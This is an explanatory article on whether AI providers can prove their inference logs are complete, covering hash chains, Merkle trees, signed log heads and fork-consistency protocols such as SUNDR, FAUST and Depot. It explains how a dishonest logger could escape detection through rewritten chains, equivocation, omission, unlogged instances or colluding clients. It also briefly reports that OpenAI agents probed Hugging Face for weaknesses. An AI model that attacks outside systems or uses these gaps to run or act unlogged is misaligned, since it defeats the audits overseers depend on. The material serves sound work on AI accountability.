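# Fork consistency and inference logs: can a provider prove that no unlogged copy of its AI model is running?

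## What is an inference log meant to prove?

An inference log is an AI provider's record of the requests sent to a model and the outputs it produces. Engineers use these logs to find faults, and investigators use them after something has gone wrong. The log is usually written by the party whose conduct is in question, so readers need some reason to believe it. Distributed systems researchers have long studied the closely related problem of how users of an untrusted server can tell whether they are all seeing the same history. One of their answers is fork consistency, which guarantees that if a server shows two users different histories, it can never again show either user the other's later operations without exposing the fault. A harder question is whether similar techniques could let a provider prove that no unlogged copy of its model is running.

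Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. This requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle any particular claim, or who should write them.

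*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's risk team has to establish which version of the model the chatbot was using, with which prompt templates and settings, and who had approved it. The audit trail the paper proposes runs from training data to release approvals, whereas an inference log covers only the individual exchanges between users and the model.

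### Weights, instances and copies

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024) describes them as the learnable parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI". On disk they are ordinary files. To use the model, an operator loads them into the memory of suitable machines and starts software that takes in a request, runs it through the weights and returns a response. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its weights loaded on particular machines. A provider with many customers runs many instances of the same model at once and starts or stops them as demand changes.

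A copy of a model's weights is identical to the original, so an instance started from it is the same model. Copying doesn't change the original weights, so inspecting them can't reveal how many other instances exist. A storage server or other equipment may record the access, but someone has to keep those records honestly. An unlogged instance is one whose work appears in none of the logs that the provider shows to users or auditors.

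The provider might be running such an instance for its own use. AI companies use their own models internally, and a log of customer traffic does not include that work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, recommends "targeted transparency" about access to and use of highly advanced internal systems, and about the company's control and oversight of them. If a company disclosed this information through logs, an outsider would still want to know that the logs were complete.

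An unlogged copy might also belong to an insider or a thief. The RAND report is about theft of weights, and Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, warn of insiders with high-level access who want to act without leaving a log entry. A provider could then sign a statement in good faith that its log is complete, and be wrong. Once stolen weights run on someone else's hardware, the provider's records of its own machines can't show how those weights are used, so any promise of completeness has to specify whose machines it covers.

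Logs are also used in audits, but an auditor who reads a million entries and finds good behaviour learns nothing about requests that went elsewhere. Coverage can be incomplete even when a company cooperates. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI set the dates in scope, and the data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) later reported related activity from May, weeks before those dates. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to have access to complete transcripts.

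### Hashes, signatures, chains and trees

Suppose a provider runs a model for two users, Ana and Ben, and an auditor checks the provider's log. Ana asks for a summary of a contract, Ben asks for a translation, and Ana then asks a follow-up question. The log has three entries, e₁, e₂ and e₃, each with a request, its response and the time. Crosby and Wallach describe a nearly identical setting, with clients who produce events, a "totally untrusted" logger who stores the events and signs for them, and auditors, at least one of whom is incorruptible. Here, however, the provider both keeps the log and produces part of every entry, because the responses come from its own machines.

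A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, such as 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. Changing one letter of Ana's summary gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Ana can therefore keep only the hash of an entry and later check whether the entry the provider shows her matches it.

A digital signature ties data to a signer. The provider computes it with a secret private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, explains that the recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence that the signatory produced it. This is called non-repudiation. If Ana keeps something the provider signed, the provider cannot easily deny to the auditor that it signed it.

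A hash chain puts each entry's hash into the next one. With H for the hash function, the three-entry log gives

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃).

The provider signs h₃ and hands it out. A short signed hash like this, which commits the signer to the whole log up to that point, is called a log head. If the provider later rewrites e₁, then h₁ changes, so h₂ and h₃ change too, and the new h₃ no longer matches the head that Ana kept. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of AI agents' runs, traces this old idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping, and credits Schneier and Kelsey with protecting the earlier entries of a log on a machine that an attacker later takes over.

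Checking a hash chain takes a lot of work, because connecting an early entry to the latest head means going through everything in between. A Merkle tree shortens the path by combining hashes in pairs. Let a, b and c be the hashes of the three entries. The provider computes p = H(a, b) and q = H(c, –), where the dash marks an empty fourth place, and then the root r = H(p, q), which it signs as the log head. If Ben wants to check that his translation is in the log, the provider sends him a and q. Ben hashes his own entry to get b, computes p and then r, and compares r with the signed head, all without seeing Ana's entries. In a log of 80 million events, the path from entry to root has 27 steps. For a log of that size, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a 3 KB proof, where a hash chain might have needed 800 MB.

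The tree also lets the auditor check that the log has only grown. Suppose a fourth entry arrives, with hash d. The new root is H(p, H(c, d)). The provider sends the auditor p, c and d, and the auditor uses them to compute the old root, with the fourth place empty, and the new root, with d in that place. If both match the signed heads, the first three entries are the same in both versions. All of this takes little computation. In 2009 the prototype took in 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, and most of the processing went into signatures.

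### Four claims about one log

A provider that calls its log trustworthy could mean any of four things.

| The provider's claim | What would make it false | Evidence an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered an entry | An edit or deletion after the provider signed | An older log head in someone else's hands, and a proof that the current log extends it |
| Everyone saw the same log | Incompatible versions for Ana and Ben | A comparison of the log heads that Ana and Ben hold |
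| The log contains every response that users received | A response with no entry | Signed receipts, which users check against the log |
| Nothing ran outside the log | Any instance that works without writing to the log | Evidence about the machines, from a source other than the log |

Each claim is stronger than the one above it, provided the earlier claims hold. Evidence for one claim does not support the next.

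Even proving that nobody has altered an entry requires something outside the provider's control. A provider that holds the only copy of the log and its heads can change e₁, recompute every hash and sign the result, and the new log will pass verification. In one of Zhao's worked cases, an agent's log is chained and signed and passes its checks, but the auditor cannot rule out a rewritten chain because no independent party holds an earlier checkpoint. Schneier and Kelsey's design protects entries made before an attacker takes over the logger, but it assumes the logger was honest until then, so it is a poor fit for a provider whose own honesty is in doubt. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for audit trails of AI agents, raises a similar objection to Amazon's CloudTrail service, whose integrity checks rest on trust in Amazon as the operator, an assumption that fails if the operator is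 a party to the dispute.

Now suppose the provider never edits anything but keeps two logs. Ana's log has e₁, e₂ and e₃. Ben's has the same first two entries but a different third. Each log is internally consistent, and each user holds a valid signed head. Showing different parties incompatible versions of the same log is called equivocation. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9943*, a 2026 specification for public registers of statements about software and other goods, defines it similarly, as inconsistent proofs with conflicting claims about what is at a given position.

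A provider equivocates when it signs two incompatible heads, meaning that neither log continues the other. Fork consistency addresses this fault. Two heads can differ and still be compatible. If Ana's head covers three entries and Ben's covers five, the longer log may just continue the shorter one, and the provider can then prove that it does. If the heads are incompatible, the two signatures together are evidence against the provider, which cannot repudiate either of them, but somebody has to compare the heads. Crosby and Wallach require either that clients pass each new head to auditors at once or that the logger publish its heads where every auditor sees the same ones.

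A log that is identical for everyone may still lack Ben's translation. The auditor can't notice the omission because it doesn't know what Ben received. Ben can notice if the provider sends a receipt with the response, which is a signed statement tying the response to a place in the log. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* lists checking that an entry is present first among the usual meanings of "verifying a log", ahead of checking that the log has only grown. How much protection this gives depends on users' checking habits. Crosby and Wallach observe that if a logger knows nobody will audit a new event, it can tamper with that event undetected. A provider that cannot predict which users will check risks being caught, so a minority of careful users may partly protect the rest.

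The claim that nothing ran outside the log is harder to test because it can be false without anyone holding a document that contradicts it. Omission means leaving an event out of every version of the log. If the provider omits Ben's translation, Ben still has the translation and can look for it in the log. But if an unlogged instance runs overnight on one of the provider's own tasks, no user has a response to look up, Ana's and Ben's heads agree, and all the checks above succeed.

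Zhao notes that financial auditing standards distinguish occurrence (the events in the books happened) from completeness (the books contain every event). Auditors test completeness by starting from outside sources, such as confirmations from third parties, and tracing them into the books. Zhao applies the distinction to AI agents and argues that no amount of hashing and signing of a party's own entries can establish completeness. A 2026 preprint by Dai and colleagues, which Zhao cites, provides some experimental support. The researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log outside that software flagged all 28.

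Crosby and Wallach's guarantee has the same limit. It covers an event only "once correctly inserted" in the log, after which nobody can hide or modify it without detection. It doesn't cover events that nobody inserts, including the unlogged activity by insiders that they cite as a danger when introducing the problem.

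## How does fork consistency expose a server that shows different histories?

Fork consistency comes from research on file storage and addresses the claim that everyone saw the same log. In 2002 David Mazières and Dennis Shasha of New York University asked what people can still be sure of when they share files through a server that none of them trusts. In *Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage*, a talk on the joint work, Mazières noted that many people have access to stored data they don't need, including system administrators, contractors and the staff of hosting sites. (A "Byzantine" machine is one that may depart from its instructions in any way.) Backups help after a crash, which everyone notices, but not after unnoticed tampering.

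This work led to SUNDR, a file system that Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004) describe in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*. Their main example is software development. At the time, the hosting service SourceForge held the code of more than 20,000 packages, so an intruder there could have secretly added flaws to programs running on millions of machines. In 2003 an intruder gained full control of the main code server of Debian, a version of Linux, and its administrators froze development for several days while they checked for damage by hand.

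A digital signature can show who wrote a file, but not whether the author has since replaced it. MIT course notes on SUNDR describe a case in which one programmer adds password protection to login.c, another adds remote login to net.c, and a third packages the code for release. If the server supplies the new net.c with the old login.c, the release may let strangers log in over the network without a password, even though both files carry valid signatures.

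No protocol can completely prevent a server from showing users different histories. Suppose Ana changes a file and goes offline, and Ben then logs in with no other way of knowing that Ana was there. Whoever controls the server can withhold Ana's change from Ben. Mazières and Shasha accepted this limit and looked for a way to turn a small deception into a failure that users could hardly miss.

### Signing the whole history

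Li and colleagues explain the idea with a deliberately inefficient "straw-man" file system that has two kinds of operation. A fetch gets a file's contents or confirms that a saved copy is still current, and a modify makes new contents visible to other users. The server keeps a list of every operation ever performed. Each operation carries its user's signature, which covers that operation and the entire history before it. The users sign here, whereas the provider signed the log heads in the inference log described earlier.

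When Ana wants to read or change a file, her client (the software acting for her) goes through these steps:

1. It takes a lock from the server, so that no other operation runs in the meantime.
2. It downloads the whole history and checks each user's most recent signature.
3. It checks that Ana's own previous operation is in the history.
4. It replays the history to build a local copy of the files, checking that each change came from someone with permission to make it.
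5. It appends Ana's new operation, signs the whole extended history, sends it to the server and releases the lock.

Checking one signature per user is enough because each signature covers everything before it. The third step works only if the client remembers what Ana last did.

The server doesn't have the users' private keys, so it can't forge an operation. It also can't remove or reorder entries in the middle of the history, because later signatures would no longer match. But it can cut off the end. If Ana's last operation is the fortieth of fifty, the server can send her client only the first forty, as if they were the whole history.

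Li and colleagues follow a history of five operations on two files, f2 and f3. With Ana and Ben as the two users, it runs:

- o₁: Ana fetches f2
- o₂: Ben modifies f3
- o₃: Ana fetches f3
- o₄: Ana modifies f2
- o₅: Ben fetches f2

Now suppose the server hides o₄ when Ben fetches f2. Ben's client downloads o₁, o₂, o₃. The signatures are valid and Ben's last operation, o₂, is present, so his client accepts the old contents of f2, appends o₅ and signs. The two users have now signed different histories:

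- Ana: o₁, o₂, o₃, o₄
- Ben: o₁, o₂, o₃, o₅

The two histories differ at the fourth entry, so neither is a prefix (an opening part) of the other. A delay in showing Ben the latest entries can't explain that difference, just as it can't explain incompatible log heads.

The server can't rejoin the two histories without being detected. If it sends Ben's history to Ana's client, the client finds o₄ missing and raises the alarm. If it sends Ana's history to Ben's client, o₅ is missing. Splicing the two into o₁, o₂, o₃, o₄, o₅ doesn't work either, because Ben's signature on o₅ covers a history without o₄. Everything Ana signs from now on will have o₄ in its history, so Ben's client will reject it, and Ana's client will reject everything Ben signs. To avoid detection, the server has to keep the two histories separate forever. Other users may join either branch, and further deceptions split the branches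 again, so the signed histories form what Mazières calls a forking tree.

The straw-man system records fetches as well as changes, even though reading a file alters nothing. The MIT notes explain that if Ben's fetch left no trace, the server could give him the old f2 and then reveal o₄ just before his next operation. His client would receive an intact history, with no sign that he had worked from an outdated file. With o₅ in the history, Ben's signature records what the server had shown him when he read the file.

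Users can also easily notice a fork by talking to each other. Ana may mention a change that Ben can't find, or they may compare their latest signed histories. If Ana's client accepts an operation by Ben, both users had the same, correct history at least until Ben performed it, so one successful comparison is enough to check everything before it. Li and colleagues also suggest a trusted "time stamp box", a machine that updates a single file through SUNDR every five seconds. Users who can see its updates know that any fork between them began within the past five seconds.

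### Version vectors

Downloading and replaying the entire history for every operation would be hopeless in practice. SUNDR replaces it with a short signed message called a version structure. One part is a hash that commits the user to the current state of all the files that only that user may write. It is the root of a hash tree, which works in the same way as the Merkle tree described earlier. The other part is a version vector, a list of counters with one for each user. (SUNDR also has counters for groups of users who share files, which the example doesn't need.)

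To perform an operation, Ana's client takes the lock and downloads the latest version structure signed by each user. It copies each user's current number into a new vector, adds one to Ana's own number and signs the result. The vector therefore records how many of each user's operations Ana had seen when she signed.

Clients compare vectors number by number. Writing x[p] for user p's number in the vector x, with zero for a missing entry, the rule is

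x ≤ y if and only if x[p] ≤ y[p] for every p.

So A-2 B-1 ≤ A-3 B-1, because Ana's number has gone up and Ben's has stayed the same. Before signing, Ana's client checks that the structures it downloaded include her previous one, and that all of them, together with the new one, fall into a single order under this rule. If either check fails, the client stops.

For the five operations, the vectors are:

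| Operation | Signed by | With an honest server | With o₄ hidden from Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| o₁: fetch f2 | Ana | A-1 | A-1 |
| o₂: modify f3 | Ben | A-1 B-1 | A-1 B-1 |
| o₃: fetch f3 | Ana | A-2 B-1 | A-2 B-1 |
| o₄: modify f2 | Ana | A-3 B-1 | A-3 B-1 |
| o₅: fetch f2 | Ben | A-3 B-2 | A-2 B-2 |

With an honest server, each vector is at least as large as the one before it in every position. When the server hides o₄, Ana signs A-3 B-1 and Ben signs A-2 B-2. Ana's number is larger in the first vector and Ben's is larger in the second, so neither vector is ≤ the other. Clients can therefore compare these vectors instead of the two full histories, neither of which was a prefix of the other. If the server tries to reveal o₄ before Ben's next operation, Ben's client will see both A-3 B-1 and its own A-2 B-2, and will stop because it can't put them in order.

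In SUNDR, this conflict convinces Ana and Ben, who know that they followed the protocol. It would be weaker evidence for an outsider, because the conflicting signatures are the users' own and they could have made up the dispute. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), a recent system for chatbot records, fixes this by having both the user and the server sign a summary of all the conversations in the user's account. The user's devices exchange these summaries to detect forks, and a conflict then carries the server's signature too.

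Li and colleagues measured how much this checking slows a file system by comparing SUNDR with NFS, a widely used network file system without these protections. They used 3 GHz Pentium IV machines and gave NFS the faster disks. A SUNDR client needed about 150 microseconds to sign a message. Creating a small file took about 6 milliseconds on NFS, and about the same on SUNDR when it didn't wait for its consistency records to reach the disk, a setting meant to simulate memory that survives a power cut. SUNDR kept up partly because it writes new data in sequence, while NFS has to wait for the disk to seek. In most stages of building the text editor Emacs from its source code, SUNDR was faster than version 2 of NFS and competitive with version 3.

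It did worse as a store for CVS, a tool programmers used to track changes to code. The test used the 717 source files of a text-formatting program. One client imported the files, two clients checked out copies, one of those two committed a new version that affected 549 files, and the other updated its copy.

| CVS step | SUNDR | SUNDR without the wait for the disk | NFS version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
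| Import | 13.0 s | 10.0 s | 4.9 s |
| Checkout | 13.5 s | 11.5 s | 11.6 s |
| Commit | 38.9 s | 32.8 s | 15.7 s |
| Update | 19.1 s | 15.9 s | 13.3 s |

The commit took about two and a half times as long as on NFS. CVS opens and closes each file several times in quick succession, and SUNDR runs its consistency protocol on every open. Li and colleagues thought a small change to CVS would remove much of the difference. But none of their file-system tests had more than three clients working at once, so the results are weak evidence about a service with thousands of users.

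### What the guarantee says exactly

The operations in the examples so far never overlap. Real operations do, which makes it less obvious what a correct history looks like. The usual standard is linearizability, which Herlihy and Wing defined in *Linearizability* (1990). It requires each operation to appear to happen at a single moment between its start and its end.

*Efficient Fork-Linearizable Access to Untrusted Shared Memory* (Cachin, shelat and Shraer, 2007) gives a more formal version. Let σ be the sequence of events that all the clients together observe, where each operation has a start and an end. Then σ is linearizable if its operations can be rearranged into a sequence π, in which they happen one at a time, that meets two requirements. If one operation ended before another started in σ, it must also come before it in π. Every result must also be correct for the order in π, so each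 read returns whatever was most recently written.

If Ana's change to f2 overlaps with Ben's fetch, Ben may get either the old or the new contents, since π can put the two operations in either order. If her change ends before his fetch starts, he must get the new contents. In the forking example, o₄ ended before o₅ started, but Ben still got the old contents, so σ isn't linearizable.

No protocol can guarantee linearizability when the server may be faulty and the users communicate only through it. The server can restore its memory to the state before Ana's last operation and respond to Ben as if that operation had never happened. Nor can a protocol guarantee sequential consistency, a weaker standard that preserves the order of each user's own operations but ignores real time between users. Cachin and colleagues give a counterexample in which Ana writes f2 and then reads f3, Ben writes f3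 and then reads f2, and the server answers both reads with the old contents. Ana's read of f3 must come before Ben's write to it, or she would have seen the new contents. All of Ana's operations must therefore come before all of Ben's, so Ben's read of f2 should have returned what Ana wrote.

Fork-linearizability allows the users' histories to split but requires each one to be correct in itself. Mazières and Shasha called the property fork consistency, and Oprea and Reiter later suggested the name fork-linearizability. For each client Cᵢ, there must be a selection σᵢ of completed operations from σ, and a sequential ordering πᵢ of σᵢ, that satisfy four conditions. In these conditions, done(Cᵢ) is the set of operations that Cᵢ has completed, o → o′ means that o ended before o′ started, and before(πᵢ, o) is the sequence of operations that come before o in πᵢ. F is the service that the server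 is supposed to provide, here the shared files.

| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A client's history contains all its own completed operations | done(Cᵢ) ⊆ σᵢ |
| 2 | The history respects real time | if o → o′, with both in σᵢ, then o comes before o′ in πᵢ |
| 3 | Every result is right for the order in the history | πᵢ satisfies the specification of F |
| 4 | An operation in two clients' histories has the same past in both | if o ∈ πᵢ ∩ πⱼ, then before(πᵢ, o) = before(πⱼ, o) |

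The forked example satisfies fork-linearizability, even though hiding o₄ from Ben breaks linearizability. Ana's history can be π_A = o₁, o₂, o₃, o₄, and Ben's can be π_B = o₁, o₂, o₃, o₅. π_A contains all of Ana's operations (o₁, o₃ and o₄), and π_B contains all of Ben's (o₂ and o₅). Both histories follow real-time order. Ben's fetch returned the old f2, which is correct in π_B because no operation there changes f2. The two histories share o₁, o₂ and o₃, and the same operations come before each of them in both histories.

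Fork-linearizability doesn't permit the server to rejoin Ana's and Ben's histories after they diverge. Suppose Ana changes f2 again (o₆), and the server shows Ben this change when he next fetches the file (o₇). Condition 3 puts o₆ in Ben's history, since he has read what it wrote. Because o₆ is also in Ana's history, condition 4 requires it to have the same past in both. Ana's o₄ comes before o₆ in her history, and Ben's o₅ comes before o₆ in his, so both o₄ and o₅ must come before o₆ in both histories. Since o₄ ended before o₅ started, condition 2 puts o₄ first. Ben's fetch o₅ should then have returned Ana's first change, but it didn't. No choice of π_A and π_B can therefore satisfy all four conditions, so a protocol that guarantees fork-linearizability has to stop Ben's client from accepting o₆.

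Cachin and colleagues also require that when the server is honest, every operation finishes and the whole history is linearizable. The survey *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems* (2015) finds the same pattern in the wider family of fork-based models, which offer linearizability with a correct server and a weaker guarantee with a faulty one. Users of an honest server therefore lose no consistency and get no false alarms.

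### One vector per operation

In SUNDR's basic protocol, the client downloads every user's latest version structure before each operation. Each structure contains a number for every user, so with n users the client downloads n × n numbers. The lock-step protocol of Cachin and colleagues sends only the vector from the most recent operation by any client. In their model, each client has one file that only it can write and everyone can read, which fits the running example if f2 belongs to Ana and f3 to Ben.

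Each client remembers the vector T that it last signed. An operation by client Cᵢ then takes three messages.

1. The client sends the server its request.
2. The server replies with the latest vector V and the signature of the client that produced it. If the request is a read, the server adds the contents of the file, which its owner has signed together with the owner's counter. It then accepts no other request until this operation is over, which is why the protocol is called lock-step.
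3. The client checks that the signature on V is valid, that T ≤ V, and that its own number is the same in both, T[i] = V[i]. For a read, it also checks that the counter signed with the file matches the owner's number in V. If everything is in order, it takes V as its new T, adds one to its own number, signs the result and sends it back with its own file, also freshly signed.

If any check fails, the client stops and, in practice, might alert an operator. At the start, all the numbers are zero and there is no signature to check.

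In the running example, the vector after o₄ is (3, 1), with Ana's counter first. Ben's client has stored (1, 1). The server can't send Ben the current vector with the old f2, because Ana signed the old contents with counter 2 and her counter in the vector is 3. It has to hide all of o₄, so it sends (2, 1) and the old file. Ben's client confirms that (1, 1) ≤ (2, 1) and that its own counter is still 1, then signs (2, 2).

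The server now has two vectors, (3, 1) and (2, 2). Ana's client will reject (2, 2) because her number has gone down, and Ben's client will reject (3, 1) for the same reason. To satisfy both, the server would need a signed vector in which Ana's number is at least 3 and Ben's is at least 2. Honest clients can never produce one, even if more of them join, because each new vector raises only the signer's number, and only by one. To reach the first such vector, either Ana would have to go from 2 to 3 when Ben is already at 2 or more, or Ben would have to go from 1 to 2 when Ana is already at 3 or more. But each of them takes that step only once, and Ana took hers when Ben was at 1, while Ben took his when Ana was at 2.

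A single vector is enough because it builds on a chain of earlier vectors that goes back to the zeros at the start, and each was checked by the client that built on it. In the full version of their paper, Cachin and colleagues trace such chains backwards to prove that a later operation always has a larger vector than the operations it depends on.

For a service with 10,000 users and four bytes per number, Cachin and colleagues calculate that their protocol sends 40 KB per operation, while SUNDR's would send 380 MB. The SUNDR figure is the worst case, 4 × 10,000² bytes, with a megabyte counted as 1,048,576 bytes. Li and colleagues point out that a client can skip most of the download when few users have been active since its last operation, though Cachin and colleagues reply that such savings leave the worst case unchanged. Even 40 KB is a lot to attach to a short request, and it grows with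 every new user. A second protocol from Cachin and colleagues' paper lets independent operations overlap, although a reader must sometimes wait for a writer. Its messages still grow in proportion to the number of users. *Don't Trust the Cloud, Verify* (Brandenburger, Cachin and Knežević, 2015) later replaced the vectors with hash chains, so the extra data per operation no longer depends on the number of users.

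The lock-step protocol's smaller messages weaken its protection against clients who collude with the server. Cachin and colleagues assume that all clients are honest, and they acknowledge that colluding clients can carry out some attacks that SUNDR prevents. Suppose a third user, Cleo, is working with the server after the fork. Cleo's client can ignore the rules and sign (3, 2, 1), with her own number last. Ana's client accepts this vector because her number is still 3 and no number has decreased. Ben's client accepts it too, so the forked histories rejoin without either client detecting the fork. In SUNDR, Ana's client would also have asked for Ben's own latest structure. His true one, A-2 B-2, conflicts with Ana's, and an older one would conflict with Cleo's. The protocol of Brandenburger and colleagues also assumes that the clients trust one another. An AI provider can open accounts on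 its own service, so it could supply as many colluding clients as it needed.

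## What does fork consistency cost, and what does it leave undetected?

Even when every client is honest, fork consistency lets the server cheat in one way, by splitting the users and keeping them apart permanently. The rollback attack that Cachin and colleagues describe works against any protocol, because the victim's client can't distinguish it from honest service.

A server that has rolled back Ana's change to f2 sends Ben's client exactly what an honest server would send if she had never made it. The client must therefore treat both servers the same way. If it accepts the old contents, the dishonest server fools it, but if it refuses them, it also rejects correct contents from an honest server. Extra signatures don't change this. The argument assumes that clients share no clock and never talk to each other.

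According to Li and colleagues, this is the only attack on the integrity or consistency of files that can escape detection under fork consistency. If the server never shows Ana or Ben the other's later work, and the two never compare what they have seen, neither client will detect the attack.

MIT's course notes argue that such a fork will probably come to light, because a server that hides one update must also hide all the later ones. That is plausible for colleagues on a software project, who notice when someone's work stops arriving. Two customers of an AI provider don't expect to see each other's conversations, so a permanent fork between them wouldn't disrupt anything.

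### Why a reader must sometimes wait

Fork-linearizability also slows down an honest server. In the lock-step protocol, after the server replies to a client, it accepts no other request until it receives that client's final signed message. This wait includes a network round trip, so if the trip takes a tenth of a second, the service can handle at most ten operations a second, however powerful the server is. If one user's phone loses its signal during the wait, all the other users have to wait too.

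SUNDR and the second protocol of Cachin and colleagues avoid most of this waiting. A client first sends a signed announcement of its next operation. The server replies with the latest signed version and a list of announced but unfinished operations. The client predicts what the owners of those operations will sign and includes hashes of its predictions in its own signed message. If the server gives different clients different lists, a later signature will fail to match a prediction. Most operations can then overlap, but a client reading a file while another is changing it still has to wait.

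Cachin and colleagues prove that no fork-linearizable protocol can avoid this last kind of waiting. Suppose one did. Ana starts to change f2, which takes several messages between her client and an honest server. Ben reads f2 once in each gap between her messages. His first read returns the old contents and his last returns the new ones. Let r be the last read that returns the old contents and r′ the next read. Between r and r′, the server received only one message from Ana, m.

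A dishonest server can stage the same two reads after Ana has finished:

1. It lets Ana complete her change while Ben is idle, and keeps a copy of its own state from just before m arrived.
2. When Ben makes read r, it answers from that copy, with the old contents.
3. It then applies m to the copy. When Ben makes read r′, it answers with the new contents.

Ana's client sent m in response to a message that would have left the server before r began, so m is the same whether or not r took place. Ben's client therefore receives exactly what an honest server would have sent during Ana's change, and cannot detect a problem. But Ana had finished before Ben made either read. Because r′ returned her change, it belongs in Ben's history, and real-time order puts it before r. Read r should then have returned the new contents, so the result isn't fork-linearizable.

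Li and colleagues explain that if a single signed message could switch a file from one state to another, the server could hold that message back and apply it long after a fork. Ben's client needs evidence that Ana's change is complete, and only Ana's client can supply it. If her laptop crashes halfway through, Ben may wait indefinitely, because he can't tell a crashed laptop from a slow network.

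The effect on a service with many simultaneous users depends on how much data they share. Ten thousand people who mostly read and write their own files would rarely delay each other. But if every operation had to read and replace one shared item, such as the head of a common log, each would have to wait for the one before it, and unreliable clients would slow everyone down.

### FAUST lets one operation slip through

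Cachin, Keidar and Shraer (2011), in *Fail-Aware Untrusted Storage*, avoid the wait by tolerating a small, temporary inconsistency. Weak fork-linearizability, their condition, relaxes fork-linearizability in two ways. First, the last operation of each client in a history may violate real-time order. Second, if two clients both see the same two operations by one client, their histories need to agree only up to the first of the two. The condition also requires causal consistency, meaning that a client that sees an operation must also see, earlier in its history, any change that could have influenced it.

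Suppose Ana finishes changing f2, and Ben then reads it twice, getting the old contents first and the new ones second. Weak fork-linearizability accepts this history for Ben:

read f2 (old), Ana's change, read f2 (new).

Ana's change is out of place, but the exemption covers it because it is her last operation in Ben's history. If the server also shows Ben her next operation, the exemption no longer covers the change, and no permitted order remains. The server can therefore show Ben one operation in this way without being detected, but would be exposed if it showed him a second.

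The gap comes from how the protocol exchanges messages. A client sends a request, and the server replies at once with the latest signed version and a list of operations in progress. The client checks the reply, signs a new version and sends it without waiting for an answer. If Ben reads a file while Ana is changing it, his client checks the version Ana signed for her previous operation, so it doesn't have to wait for the new one.

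Because operations overlap, counters alone can't show that two clients saw them in the same order. Each version therefore has a vector V of counters and a vector M of hashes, where M[k] summarises the sequence of operations up to client k's latest. The rule for comparing versions becomes

(V, M) ≤ (V′, M′) if and only if V[k] ≤ V′[k] for every k, and M[k] = M′[k] wherever V[k] = V′[k].

If neither of two versions is ≤ the other, the server has shown their signers different histories.

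FAUST, the complete system, adds a way for clients to learn which of their operations are stable. An operation is stable with respect to another client once both are guaranteed to have the same history up to that operation. FAUST drops the assumption that clients never communicate with each other, and gives each pair a slow but reliable channel that works even if the two are never online at the same time.

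In the paper's example, Alice and Bob are working in Europe while Carlos is asleep in America. After Alice's tenth operation, her client reports the vector [10, 8, 3], which means that her history agrees with Bob's up to her eighth operation and with Carlos's up to her third. She can't yet tell whether Carlos is offline or the server is hiding his work, but she can keep working and treat her last seven operations as provisional.

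The client updates this vector by periodically reading the other users' files in turn. If it hears nothing new from a user for a set time, it contacts that user's client directly and asks for the latest version that client knows. If the versions are compatible, more operations may become stable. If they conflict, the client alerts the other clients and stops. An honest server never triggers an alarm, and every completed operation eventually either becomes stable with respect to each working client or leads to an alarm. Cachin, Keidar and Shraer add that if the server signs its replies, any misbehaviour leaves evidence that the server can't repudiate.

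This works only among clients who trust one another. A FAUST client also stops when another client reports a failure, so one lying client could shut the service down. FAUST's messages also grow with the number of users, as in the earlier vector-based protocols.

### Operations that abort, and forks that rejoin

*Abortable Fork-Linearizable Storage* (Majuntke, Dobre and colleagues) keeps full fork-linearizability and lets operations fail instead of making them wait. In its Linear protocol, a client contacts the server twice for each operation. If another client's first message arrives between the two, the server aborts the older operation, so a crashed client can't block the others. But on a busy service where requests keep arriving less than a round trip apart, Linear would abort every operation except the last.

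The other protocol, Concur, aborts operations only if they compete for the same file, but its messages grow with the square of the number of clients, while Linear's grow in direct proportion. An aborted write may still take effect if another client reads it, so a client can't assume that an aborted operation changed nothing.

Fork-* consistency comes from work on replicated services, which keep copies on several servers. Standard designs with 3f + 1 servers behave correctly if at most f of them are faulty, but guarantee nothing if more are. Li and Mazières set out to limit the damage in that case in *Beyond One-third Faulty Replicas in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems*. Under fork-* consistency, forked histories can rejoin once before the fault shows, much as in FAUST, but real-time order still applies to every operation.

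Cachin, Keidar and Shraer show that fork-* consistency is a poor trade-off with a single server. The staged reads still force clients to wait sometimes, and fork-* consistency also permits violations of causal order. Ana might change f2, and Ben might read her change and edit f3 to match. A third user could then receive Ben's new f3 with the old f2, as in the software release that combined a new net.c with an outdated login.c.

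All these approaches can leave honest users permanently divided. Mahajan, Setty and colleagues (2011) consider this unacceptable for many storage services. Their system, Depot, lets clients switch between servers and exchange updates directly, so one server can't keep them divided by withholding data. Clients sign their updates, and each update includes a hash of the history it depends on. A faulty client can still sign two conflicting updates and send them to different people.

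Suppose Cleo signs two updates that follow the same earlier one, and neither mentions the other. Ana receives one and Ben receives the other. In a system that only detects forks, Ana and Ben could never exchange updates again, though both are honest. Depot's software instead treats Cleo as two separate users from that point on, so Ana and Ben accept both branches as simultaneous work. If both branches changed the same item, a read returns both versions, and the application handles the conflict. This condition is called fork-join-causal consistency.

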